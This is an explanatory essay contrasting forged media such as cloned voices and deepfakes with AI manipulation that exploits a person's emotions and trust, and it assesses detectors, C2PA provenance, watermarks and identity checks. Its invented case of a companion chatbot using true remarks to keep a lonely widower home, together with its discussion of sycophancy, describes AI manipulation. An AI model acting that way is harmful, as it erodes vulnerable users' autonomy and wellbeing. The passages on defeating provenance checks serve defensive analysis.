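# Forged Content and Exploited Cognition: Two Routes to Deception with AI

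## What is the difference between forging content and exploiting how a person thinks?

People can use AI to mislead or steer others in two broad ways. They can fabricate something, such as a voice, face, document or identity, or they can exploit how the target reasons, feels and trusts, which may require no fabrication. Two invented but ordinary cases show the contrast.

An accounts clerk gets a call from someone who sounds like her finance director, asking her to pay an invoice into a new account before noon. Software cloned the voice from recordings of the director, and the account belongs to a thief. The clerk has not reasoned badly, because her job is to pay what the director tells her to pay, and she would have been right to do it if the caller had been the director.

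A widower talks every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot app built for friendship. The app uses its own name, and he knows it is software. When he mentions that he might have dinner with a neighbour, it replies that he came home sad from the last two such dinners, that his daughter has not phoned this week, and that it will be there all evening if he would rather stay in. Everything it says is true, and he told it about the dinners and his daughter himself. He stays in, as he has most evenings since the spring.

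The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes close counterparts to both cases. It describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and cites studies in which companion apps that developers had tuned for engagement fostered psychological dependence. An audio expert might find the forgery in a recording of the phone call, but even a long study of the companion's messages could turn up nothing false.

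### The terms

Deception, in its traditional philosophical sense, means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains what this requires. The attempt must succeed, so a thief whose cloned voice fools nobody has only tried to deceive. The deceiver need not say anything, since a householder who wants to trap a burglar can pack a bag in plain view, as if for a holiday. Any statement the deceiver does make can be true, as when an academic books a hotel room as "Dr", hoping that the staff will take him for a rich physician.

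The traditional definition also requires the deceiver to know or believe that the belief is false, but some philosophers reject this requirement. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he still seems to have deceived her. The looser definition fits machine-written text well, because the person who sends it out in bulk may neither know nor care which parts are true.

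Forged content means media, documents or identities that someone has fabricated or altered so that they pass for something they are not. A synthetic voice that reads an audiobook and is labeled as synthetic is therefore not forged, but usage in the research literature blurs this distinction. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) reviewed 826 papers and found an explicit or implied definition in 659 of them. Of those, 94.7% included deceptive uses and 16.7% included non-deceptive ones such as research, education and entertainment (a paper could count under both). The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the papers, with human review of 120 where its reasoning and its answer disagreed. They still show that the term "deepfake" usually implies deceit, even though the technology can be used without it.

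Rational persuasion influences people through honest reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. Manipulation influences people by bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason, often without their awareness. Exploited cognition, the second route to deception, influences people through their biases, emotions, needs or habits of trust, with or without fabricated content.

Manipulation need not leave the target with a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) describes ten tactics that a man called Irving could use on Tonya after failing to give her good enough reasons to do what he wants. Some involve falsehood, such as exaggerating the advantages of his plan. But he can also make her feel guilty, nag her until she gives in, dwell on something she really does fear, or let her know that he will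 sulk and withdraw his friendship. If Irving would in fact sulk, then Tonya gives way because of a true belief about him. He has not deceived her in the strict sense, though most people would say that he manipulated her. The second route therefore includes some manipulation that is not deception, such as the widower's evenings.

### Two current definitions of manipulation

Researchers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, as two definitions from 2026 show. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), instead defines it as influencing a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the target's capacity to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and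 biases or by misrepresenting information.

A person being guilt-tripped usually knows what is happening, so a definition of manipulation based on the target's awareness tends to exclude guilt trips, while one based on the target's reasoning can include them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as counterexamples, all of which are fairly obvious to the target. The definition could instead say that the manipulator hides the intention rather than the influence. That helps with some cases, but people who nag seldom hide their intention either.

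Defining manipulation by its effect on reasoning has the opposite problem. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, the term covers little beyond the popular idea of hypnosis and subliminal advertising, and none of Irving's tactics qualifies. The DeepMind wording avoids this by using "depreciating", which lets partial damage count. But many emotional appeals weaken deliberation a little, and the definition sets no threshold. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper, argues that counterexamples seriously undermine both the hidden-influence and the bypassing accounts, and it also rejects the most influential alternative, that manipulation is a kind of trickery.

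The choice of definition affects how one classifies a conversation with an AI system. In one experimental condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal but did not tell it to use manipulative tactics, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A participant who does not know the goal lacks full awareness, so the exchange already looks suspect under the awareness definition. Under the DeepMind definition, it falls short of rational persuasion, which requires transparent goals, but it is manipulation only if the model also undercuts the participant's reasoning. The researchers therefore counted manipulative cues in the model's messages.

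They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it tries to subvert a person's judgement. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. So an attempt at manipulation counts as manipulation even if it fails, unlike an attempt at deception.

The word "deliberately" raises a further difficulty. Perhaps nobody at the companion company wants the widower to miss his dinner; the developers may just have trained the app on whatever kept users talking. Bengio and colleagues allow for manipulative effects that no one intended. If the definition requires a deliberate manipulator, we have to identify one in the company or the model, or else conclude that nothing manipulative happened. The broader term, exploited cognition, avoids this problem because it describes how the influence works without specifying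 who, if anyone, intended it.

People disagree about where legitimate influence ends, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Both statements are true and the surgeon has to say one of them first, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear the survival rate. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from nudging, which means changing how a choice is laid out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no consensus among philosophers about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. It also points out that although some framing is unavoidable, that does not excuse every deliberate use of it, just as passengers on a packed train cannot avoid bumping into each other but may not deliberately bump a rival out of the door.

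### Two questions that separate the routes

Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, so in their usage the thief manipulates the clerk and the app manipulates the widower. Two thought experiments separate the two routes better than the word "manipulation" does on its own.

- **The forgery question.** Replace every fake element with its genuine counterpart. Does the attempt still work?
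- **The target question.** Replace the target with another person. Does the attempt have to change?

In the clerk's case, the genuine counterpart of the cloned voice is the thief's own voice, under his own name. It is not the real director making the same request, because that would not be an attack. The clerk would hang up on a stranger who asked for money, so the attack depended on the forgery. The companion app has no fake element to replace, so it remains exactly as effective when we apply the forgery question.

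The results reverse when the target changes. The thief could use the same recording equally well on any clerk who takes orders from that director, but the companion's remarks would be useless on someone whose daughter calls every day and who enjoys dinner parties.

The target question is the weaker of the two. An attempt may have to change for a new target for good reasons, as when a teacher adapts an explanation to a pupil. An attempt that needs no change may still be exploitative, because some pressures, such as urgency or fear of missing out, work on nearly everyone. The question tests only whether an attempt depends on facts about a particular person. To decide whether that dependence is exploitative, we have to return to the definition of rational persuasion and ask whether the person could examine what they were given and reject it.

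Forgery and exploitation can occur together or separately, which gives four combinations.

| | **Exploits biases, emotions, needs or trust** | **Does not** |
|---|---|---|
| **Something is forged** | A cloned voice of a relative in distress begs for money at once | A deepfake video gets a fraudster past an automated identity check |
| **Nothing is forged** | A companion app uses true remarks to keep a lonely user from going out | A chatbot answers a conspiracy believer's argument with checkable facts |

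The relative in distress belongs in the mixed cell because the scam relies on both forged content and how the victim thinks. The fraudster would fail if he used his own voice, and he would need to imitate a different relative for a different victim. Panic also makes it harder for the victim to stop and think. The clerk's case is near the border between the two upper cells. A calm instruction from the director relies almost wholly on the forgery, and each added note of urgency moves the case to the left.

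Identity checks are the purest case of forgery, because when software does the checking, there is no person whose thinking can be exploited. According to a security analysis quoted by Bengio and colleagues, fraudsters widely use certain deepfake tools to get around verification procedures.

In the remaining cell, Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,190 people each had a three-turn conversation about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least two months. When one participant doubted that burning jet fuel could melt the steel of the World Trade Center, GPT-4 replied that steel does not have to melt, because it loses about half its strength at 650°C. This reply addressed that participant's argument and would have meant little to someone with a different theory, so the answer to the target question is "yes", although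 the participant could look the figure up. Bengio and colleagues call the result only "arguably" beneficial. The hedge is fair, because applying the DeepMind criterion of transparent goals requires knowing whether participants understood that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds.

Tools that detect synthetic media, records of a file's origin and identity checks are all ways to find a mismatch between what something is and what it passes for. They can therefore help defend against the deception in the upper row of the table, but not that in the lower row, which involves no such mismatch.

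### Earlier versions in computer security

Security researchers drew a related distinction long before laptops could clone voices. In August 2000, a 23-year-old sent a forged press release to Internet Wire, a distribution service, claiming that the chief executive of Emulex, a technology company, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Internet Wire checked neither the origin nor the content. Emulex's shares fell from $113 to $43, which cut the company's value by about $2.5 billion, but recovered most of the loss within the day.

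That October, the security specialist Bruce Schneier used the hoax to introduce what he called semantic attacks. Schneier (2000) used a scheme from the military analyst Martin Libicki to distinguish physical attacks on wires and machines, syntactic attacks on the logic of software, and semantic attacks on "the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". He argued that digital signatures and authentication would not be enough against semantic attacks, because any solution had to deal with people.

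Schneier's lead example, Emulex, fits that argument poorly. It was a plain forgery, and a service that required a verified signature would very likely have stopped it. Schneier also noted that the people who lost most had preprogrammed sell orders, so some of the damage came through software, without anyone judging the news. His other example, brokers who post false claims on message boards to push up a share price, fits better. A signature on such a post would confirm who wrote it but not whether the claim was true.

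The magazine article *Cognitive hacking* (2002) started from the same hoax. Cybenko, Giani and Thompson took the idea further in *Cognitive Hacking* (2003), where they defined cognitive hacking as an attack on an information system that succeeds only by changing users' perceptions and behaviour. They contrasted it with autonomous attacks, which run entirely inside the machines, such as one that uses a flaw in a web server to take control of it.

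Their concept sounds like the second route but mostly describes the first, and their mathematics shows why. *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, by Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, models the victim as a gambler at a horse race. Horse *i* wins with probability pᵢ and pays oᵢ dollars per dollar staked, and the gambler stakes a share bᵢ of his wealth on it. His wealth then grows at an average rate of

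W = Σ pᵢ log(bᵢ oᵢ)

and he does best by betting in proportion to the probabilities, bᵢ = pᵢ. The attacker tampers with what the gambler believes about p or o, so that W looks larger than it is.

Suppose two horses are evenly matched and each pays two dollars for every dollar bet. If the gambler bets half his money on each, he breaks even. Now a false report convinces him that the first horse wins 90% of the time. He bets 90% of his money on it and the rest on the second, expecting his wealth to grow by about 44% a race. It actually shrinks by 40% a race, on average. Like the accounts clerk, he made no mistake in reasoning but acted on a false input.

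The paper's working definition expresses much the same idea in words, since it has the attacker influence people "through misinformation". A companion app that says only true things falls outside it. The paper does not count advertising as cognitive hacking, but acknowledges that the line between advertising and share manipulation through false postings is difficult to draw. Its countermeasures include authenticating a source and scoring the source's accuracy over repeated trials. Authentication would have caught the Emulex release, and scoring might in time expose the dishonest brokers, but the widower's companion would pass both checks.

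The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the two routes in separate sections. The section on AI-generated content and criminal activity covers the harms of fake content "other than by manipulation", including fraud, extortion and fake intimate imagery. The next section, on manipulation, covers persuasive chatbots, emotional dependence and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Bengio and colleagues observe that research attention has shifted since January 2025 from the mass broadcasting of misleading content towards these subtler forms of manipulation.

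The discussions of forged content and manipulation refer to each other, mainly because of scams. A criminal who talks someone into sending money may need both a fake voice and a sense of what will frighten the victim. The proposed remedies overlap less. The discussion of fake content covers detectors, watermarks and logs of what AI systems have produced, while the discussion of manipulation covers how developers train models, how to monitor a model's output, and whether education helps users resist. Both include labels that mark content as AI-generated.

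## What do detection, provenance and identity checks actually test?

The accounts clerk paid because she recognised the finance director's voice. For most of the telephone's history that was a good reason to pay, since hardly anyone else could produce that voice. People treat recordings, official-looking documents and familiar voices as evidence because faking them used to take skill, money and time. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) makes this point about video and audio, which people trust more than a sketch or a spoken claim, partly because they were so hard to fake. Cheap software lets forgers exploit trust that people formed when forgery was difficult.

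### What a recording is worth as evidence

The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. He used Brian Skyrms's account of information, on which a signal carries information to the extent that it changes the probability of what it signals. Fallis's main illustration, which Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*, is the coral snake, a brightly coloured venomous species that some harmless king snakes closely resemble.

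Suppose a wood contains 100 snakes, of which 10 are venomous coral snakes with bright bands and 90 are plain and harmless. Seeing bright bands on a snake raises the probability that it is venomous from 10% to 100%. Now suppose that 10 of the harmless snakes are king snakes with the same bands. Seeing the bands now raises the probability only to 50%, so they are weaker evidence of venom even though the coral snakes look the same as before.

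A video of a politician making a gaffe is likewise evidence only to the extent that such a video is more likely to exist if the gaffe happened than if it didn't. When fakes are easy to make, such a video is more likely to exist even if the gaffe never happened, so a genuine video also becomes weaker evidence.

Harris concludes that this effect depends on how likely fakes are to exist. Requiring only that someone could make them seems too sceptical, because any speaker could lie and people still learn from one another, though a banknote that anyone could counterfeit is arguably poor evidence of its own genuineness even if nobody has tried. The likelihood of fakes explains why a video of a politician using a slur is more suspect than one of the same politician repeating a platitude, which few people would bother to forge. By the same reasoning, the clerk should be warier of a call about a new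 bank account than of one about the office party.

The damage fakes do is a matter of degree. *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves*, a reply to Fallis, accepts that fakes may produce more false positives but argues that the threat could still be negligible. The snake example is consistent with this, because if the wood contained one king snake instead of ten, ten of the eleven banded snakes would still be venomous.

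The philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings help make what people say more reliable, even when it isn't recorded. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2020) starts from the fact that most knowledge comes from other people's word. Listeners can rely on it partly because insincere or incompetent speakers risk their reputations. Recordings raise that risk in two ways. Sometimes they correct a particular falsehood. Richard Nixon spent months denying any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. More often, people speak more carefully because they know that someone may be recording. Rini suspects that this second effect is more important, but she supports the claim with political examples, not measurements.

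One of her examples is a denial that easy voice cloning would have made more plausible. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. Fukuda admitted that the voice perhaps sounded like his, but said he could not tell because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon had to resign.

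Detectors, provenance records and identity checks are attempts to replace the protection that the cost of faking used to provide.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. To build one for cloned voices, developers collect many recordings, label each as genuine or synthetic, and adjust the program until it separates the two groups well. The program then measures features of each new recording, such as how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies, and combines them into a score, perhaps between 0 and 1. A higher score means the recording is more like the synthetic examples, but a score of 0.8 does not by itself mean an 80% chance that the recording is fake.

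Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more forgeries but also flags more genuine calls. The right setting depends on how bad a missed forgery is compared with a false alarm, which nobody can work out from the recordings.

The probability that an alert is correct also depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose a company receives 100,000 calls, and 1 in 1,000 is forged. Its detector catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine calls.

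| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forged calls** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Genuine calls** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts, or less than 2%, are correct, so when an employee hears the alarm, the call is probably genuine. The detector catches nine in ten forgeries, but it also flags 5% of genuine calls, and genuine calls are so common that these false alarms far outnumber all the forgeries.

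The alert still carries information in Fallis's sense, because it raises the probability of forgery from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57. The absence of an alert is also informative, because only about 1 in 9,500 unflagged calls is forged. The company could make the same detector much more useful by applying it only where forgery is more likely. If 1 in 10 calls requesting a change of bank account is forged, then 1,000 such calls produce 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones, so an employee should take each alert seriously.

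Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would make errors as a forgery detector. It would flag an openly labelled synthetic audiobook and miss a human impressionist. Rini describes a well-known fake video of Barack Obama in which the mimic Jordan Peele provided the voice. A detector that checked only for synthetic speech should not have flagged it.

### How a provenance record works

The maker of a file can attach a provenance record stating its origin, so nobody has to infer the origin from the content. The best-known specification for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an industry-led effort whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and points out that it is not a government or international standard.

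C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of someone taking a photograph with a camera that supports the system. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. **Hash.** The camera puts the bytes of the photograph through a mathematical function that produces a short string, called a hash. Changing even one of those bytes produces a different hash.
2. **Assertions.** The camera writes a set of statements about the photograph. They include details of the camera itself, a thumbnail of the image, and the hash.
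3. **Signature.** The camera lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this claim.
4. **Manifest.** The camera packs the assertions, claim and signature together into a manifest and embeds it in the image file. If someone later edits the photograph with compatible software, the software adds a manifest of its own and keeps the earlier one.
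5. **Trust list.** A certificate links the key to a named signer. C2PA maintains a list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts.
6. **Validation.** A program called a validator checks the file when someone opens it. C2PA (2026) sets out the order in version 2.3 of the specification: the claim, the signature, the time-stamp, whether anyone has revoked the certificate, the assertions, any earlier files that went into this one, and finally the content itself.

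The trust list covers makers of hardware and software, so a trusted signature on a photograph may identify the camera but not the photographer. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, software for reading these records extracts what the creator or publisher put there and tests whether anyone has tampered with it since. The software does not run any AI check on the content or assess whether the picture looks real.

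AI companies can use the same system to disclose that media is synthetic. In an example from C2PA's guidance for implementers, a model generates a video from a text prompt, and the manifest records that the file is newly created and that its source is a trained algorithm.

A manifest is easy to lose because it is separate from the picture. Even saving an image in a different format changes its bytes, so the hash no longer matches although the picture looks the same. One remedy is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern that software adds to the pixels or sound and that a matching decoder can read. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a watermark usually carries either information about the file's origin or an identification number for looking that information up. It can therefore lead back to a manifest that the file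 has lost. A content fingerprint serves a similar purpose without adding anything to the file. Software computes it from the picture or sound and searches a database for a match.

Reading a watermark also involves a score and a threshold. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used a 256-bit watermark and scored each image by the proportion of bits the decoder recovered correctly. They counted the watermark as present if the decoder recovered at least three quarters of the bits, or 192. If an unmarked image produced truly random bits, about half would match on average, and 192 matches would be eight standard deviations above that average, so a false alarm by chance would be extremely rare.

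Finding a watermark can therefore be far stronger evidence than a positive result from a classifier. Finding no watermark is much less informative, because the image may have come from a camera, a generator that adds no watermark, or a generator whose watermark someone has removed.

### How identity checks work

The clerk had only a live call and no file to inspect. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) describes a similar case, a hurried call that seems to come from a relative in trouble but uses an AI imitation of the relative's voice and a faked caller ID. Identity checks are for situations like these, where someone needs to know who or what is at the other end.

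**Liveness tests**, which are common when people open accounts remotely, are meant to establish that a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. Without one, a printed photograph of the right person might pass the software's comparison with the photograph on an identity document. The applicant may have to turn their head or read out random digits, or the software may analyse depth, skin texture and reflections without requiring any action. Voice systems can similarly require the speaker to say an unpredictable phrase. A fraudster who can generate a convincing face or voice in real time may be able to follow these instructions too.

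**Cryptographic login**, such as with passkeys, tests whether someone can use a registered device, rather than checking a face or voice. When a user registers, their device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the website. At each login the website sends a new random number, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Recording an old login does not help a thief, because the next random number will be different. An imitation website does not help much either, because the device ties each key to the genuine site's address. The person logging in could still be a thief who knows how to unlock the device, or the rightful owner following a fraudster's instructions.

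**Calling back on a known number** needs no new technology. The clerk hangs up, finds the director's number in the staff directory, and calls him to ask whether he wants the payment made. A thief can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but this does not redirect the clerk's outgoing call. The callback number must come from a source the caller does not control, so a number the caller provides is useless.

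**Proof of personhood** is a proposed defense against automated accounts that pose as people. An issuer would check once that an applicant is a human who has not enrolled before, perhaps by meeting them or scanning their iris, and would give them a digital credential. The holder could use cryptography to show a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name. A site could allow one account per credential, which would make it hard to run thousands of fake users. But it would not stop real people from trolling for pay under an invented identity or posting text that a chatbot wrote.

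### Claimed origin and actual origin

Each check reads a limited input and answers a narrow question about it.

| Check | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | The sound, pixels or text | Is this more like the machine-made examples or the genuine ones? |
| **C2PA validation** | The manifest, certificate and file | Did this signer sign this record, and do the record and the file still match? |
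| **Watermark reader** | A pattern in the pixels or sound | Does this file carry this particular mark? |
| **Liveness test** | A live camera or microphone feed | Is a living person present now? |
| **Cryptographic login** | A signed random number | Does this device hold the registered key? |
| **Call-back** | A conversation on an independently found number | Does the person who answers confirm the request? |
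| **Proof of personhood** | A digital credential | Has an issuer accepted the holder as a distinct human being? |

Detection, provenance and identity checks all test where something came from or who is at the other end. They help against forgery because a forger always makes a false claim about one of these, if only by implication. The thief's call implied that the director was speaking, and a call-back would have shown that it was someone else.

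The inputs to these checks don't show whether a statement is true, what the speaker hopes to achieve with it, or how it affects the listener. Even with perfect accuracy, a detector would establish only how the sound was made, and a login only who holds the key.

In a 2026 paper on C2PA, Nemecek and colleagues write that a valid signature shows which key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since, but does not certify that the record's assertions are true. To demonstrate this, they prepared two kinds of manifest for AI-generated images. The honest version named the image generator and disclosed that the image was synthetic. The misleading version described an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for the image's source. They signed both with the same key, and both signatures were valid.

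The researchers used a certificate they had issued themselves in the demonstration, so a validator that checked C2PA's trust list would have had no reason to trust the signer. But they were testing what a signature covers, which would be the same for a signer on the list. Young and colleagues likewise say that validated provenance is "not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

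According to a guiding principle quoted in C2PA's specification, the system should check only whether the assertions in provenance data belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering. It should not judge whether the data is good or bad. Some of the confusion comes from the word "authenticity". The specification defines it as a set of facts that someone can verify cryptographically as untampered with, so a file can be authentic in this sense and still mislead. Golaszewski and colleagues use the word for matters such as whether the content truthfully represents real events, and they conclude that C2PA provides evidence of provenance but no proof of authenticity.

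The widower would learn nothing new about his companion app from these checks. A signature could confirm that the app's messages came from the company unaltered, but knowing this would give him no reason to go to dinner.

Knowing the origin of a statement does help people judge whether it is true, though only indirectly. A reader who knows that a report really came from a careful newspaper has good reason to believe it, but has to know the newspaper's record already. Rini's argument points to a second benefit, because a signature that ties people to their words gives them more to lose by lying. However, the threat of exposure only deters people from saying things that someone could later show to be false, and the companion app has said nothing of that kind. EBU (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, similarly treats detection and authentication as only part of a wider verification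 process that helps determine whether information is correct.

It is harder to say whether a speaker's aim counts as part of a message's origin. Jain and colleagues define the context of a communication as its "who, why, where, when, and how", as distinct from its content. The "why" matters for political propaganda, which in their account hides both the interest behind a message and the reason it reached a particular person. A provenance record could name the organisation that paid for an advertisement, which might help a reader guess the motive. The record could also include a statement of purpose, but the validator could confirm only that the signer had made the statement, not whether it was true.

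### A genuine photograph with a false caption

The distinction between origin and truth is harder to draw for a real photograph with a false caption. Suppose someone photographs a flooded underpass in March 2023, and three years later a stranger posts the picture as last night's flood in another city. A detector should pass the photograph because it isn't forged. If the camera signed it and the manifest has survived, the signature will be valid too. But viewers will wrongly believe that the picture shows last night's flood.

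Provenance can help here, because content credentials can record when and where a device created a file. A reader who opens the record can then see that a file presented as new is, for example, three years old. C2PA had this sort of problem in mind, since the introduction to its specification mentions "mis-attributed and mis-contextualized content" among the threats to trust in media.

The example is consistent with the argument about origin, because this caption makes a claim about origin. It states when and where the photograph was taken, which is the kind of information the record contains. The validator does not read the caption, so a person or another program has to compare it with the record. That comparison requires the record to include a reliable date and place, and Golaszewski and colleagues found ways to alter both without detection.

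Now suppose the caption gives the right city and date but adds that the flood happened because the mayor ignored an engineer's warning. The manifest contains nothing to check that claim against, so someone would have to find the engineer or the warning letter. If a news agency signed the photograph and caption together, the signature would prove that the agency had made the accusation and give the agency a reason to be careful, but it would not show that the mayor had ignored anyone.

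A genuine recording can mislead even when nobody has captioned it dishonestly. Rini mentions the journalist Max Holland's theory about Abraham Zapruder's film of President Kennedy's assassination in 1963. According to Holland, the official investigators assumed that the film covered the whole attack, when the first shot came before Zapruder started his camera. In his account, they tried to fit all three shots into the length of the film, and conspiracy theorists seized on the resulting inconsistencies. A record of exactly when the camera started would have helped only if the investigators had also known when the first shot was fired, which they could not have learned from the film.

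## How well do these checks stop forgeries in practice?

Detection, provenance and identity checks address forgery in principle, and would do so even if every current product were faulty. The contrast with exploited cognition depends only on that principle, because the widower's companion would still pass the checks if engineers fixed every fault described below. But whether the thief gets the clerk's money depends on how well they work now.

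### What people can hear and see

The clerk's first protection is her ability to recognize a voice. Bengio and colleagues report that people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. The figure comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). For that study, Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 voices with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers cloning for as little as $5 a month. They then played 304 listeners pairs of short clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking in both.

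The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Nobody had told the listeners that some voices might be artificial, so these answers measure how closely a clone resembles its original to someone with no reason for suspicion. The clerk is in roughly the same situation, although she knows the director's voice and the listeners were hearing strangers.

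A second group of 300 judged whether each clip was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices (guessing would give 50%). Longer clips and unscripted speech made their answers more accurate. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) also found that listeners tend to label clones as human. Brief training doesn't seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, training made listeners' brains respond differently to real and artificial voices, but the listeners were no better at telling the voices apart.

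Bengio and colleagues write that warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, citing a 2022 working paper. The published version is *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), and its design makes that comparison hard to interpret. Participants in the UK watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group was told beforehand that at least one clip was a deepfake, and 21.6% of that group picked out only the fake. The warning did not identify the fake clip, so the experiment did not test the kind of label a platform would attach to a particular video.

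The 21.6% also comes from a demanding measure. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judged each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only about 12% of the time. Among people who picked just one clip, 39.3% chose the fake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. But 45% of the warned group picked more than one clip, so they suspected at least one genuine video. The study instead asked unwarned participants whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, and about a third said yes, whether or not they had seen the fake. None of these results measure whether a video still influences people who know it is fake.

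Viewers do react to visible flaws. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that a deepfaked presenter made an educational video less credible. But they collected their data in September 2023, and better generators leave fewer flaws to notice.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Detection software can pick up traces that people miss, but it may have learned them from fakes unlike the ones in circulation. To test this, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, all of which people had flagged as possibly manipulated during 2024. Most of the detectors they tried had scored almost perfectly on older academic collections.

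Bengio and colleagues summarise the result as performance "about 50% worse" on real-world deepfakes. The measure that fell was AUC, the area under the curve that plots fakes caught against false alarms at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5, so a detector whose AUC fell 50% from a perfect score would do no better than chance, even though "50% worse" suggests it kept half its ability.

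| | Open-source models: average AUC on their original tests | Same models: average AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial model: accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Video** | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| **Audio** | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% |
| **Images** | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% |

The averages cover three models for each medium. They imply falls of about 48% for audio and 45% for images, which match the figures in the paper's abstract. For video they imply a fall of about 41%, but the abstract gives 50%.

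Commercial detectors did much better, though none reached 90%. The best image model was almost always right when it called something fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio result probably overstates how well the software performs. When the researchers could not determine from a recording's source whether it was real, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the labels used to score those detectors depended partly on their own verdicts.

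The best audio model caught 84% of the fakes and, judging by its other scores, wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine recordings. Even if it did equally well on telephone calls, it would raise roughly 7,000 false alarms for the company with 100,000 calls, of which 1 in 1,000 is forged, while catching 84 of the 100 forgeries.

Much of the open-source models' failure came from outdated training data. Chandra and colleagues retrained the models on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the rest, and the best audio model reached 86% accuracy, close to the commercial leader. But background music still reduced the retrained audio models' accuracy by about 18%, and people who make deepfakes often add music.

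Detectors probably do better on ordinary material than the collection suggests, because users tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. The commercial results date from December 2024, so they don't measure how well today's detectors work against today's generators.

### Signed records in the field

Provenance records help only if files carry them. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon among recent products that support C2PA, and Nemecek and colleagues add Adobe Photoshop and Sony cameras. A survey that Nemecek and colleagues cite found adequate watermarking in 38% of AI image generators and C2PA-style labelling in 18%. Those figures measure the share of products, not the share of pictures in circulation that carry a valid record. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no provenance result until C2PA is more widespread.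 Social media platforms also differ greatly in how they display the records they receive.

A forger can strip the record from a file and sign a new one, so a validator has to recognise signing keys that forgers have obtained. In one demonstration that Golaszewski and colleagues describe, a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. Both validators had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which relies largely on what companies report about themselves. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, out of concern for users' privacy.

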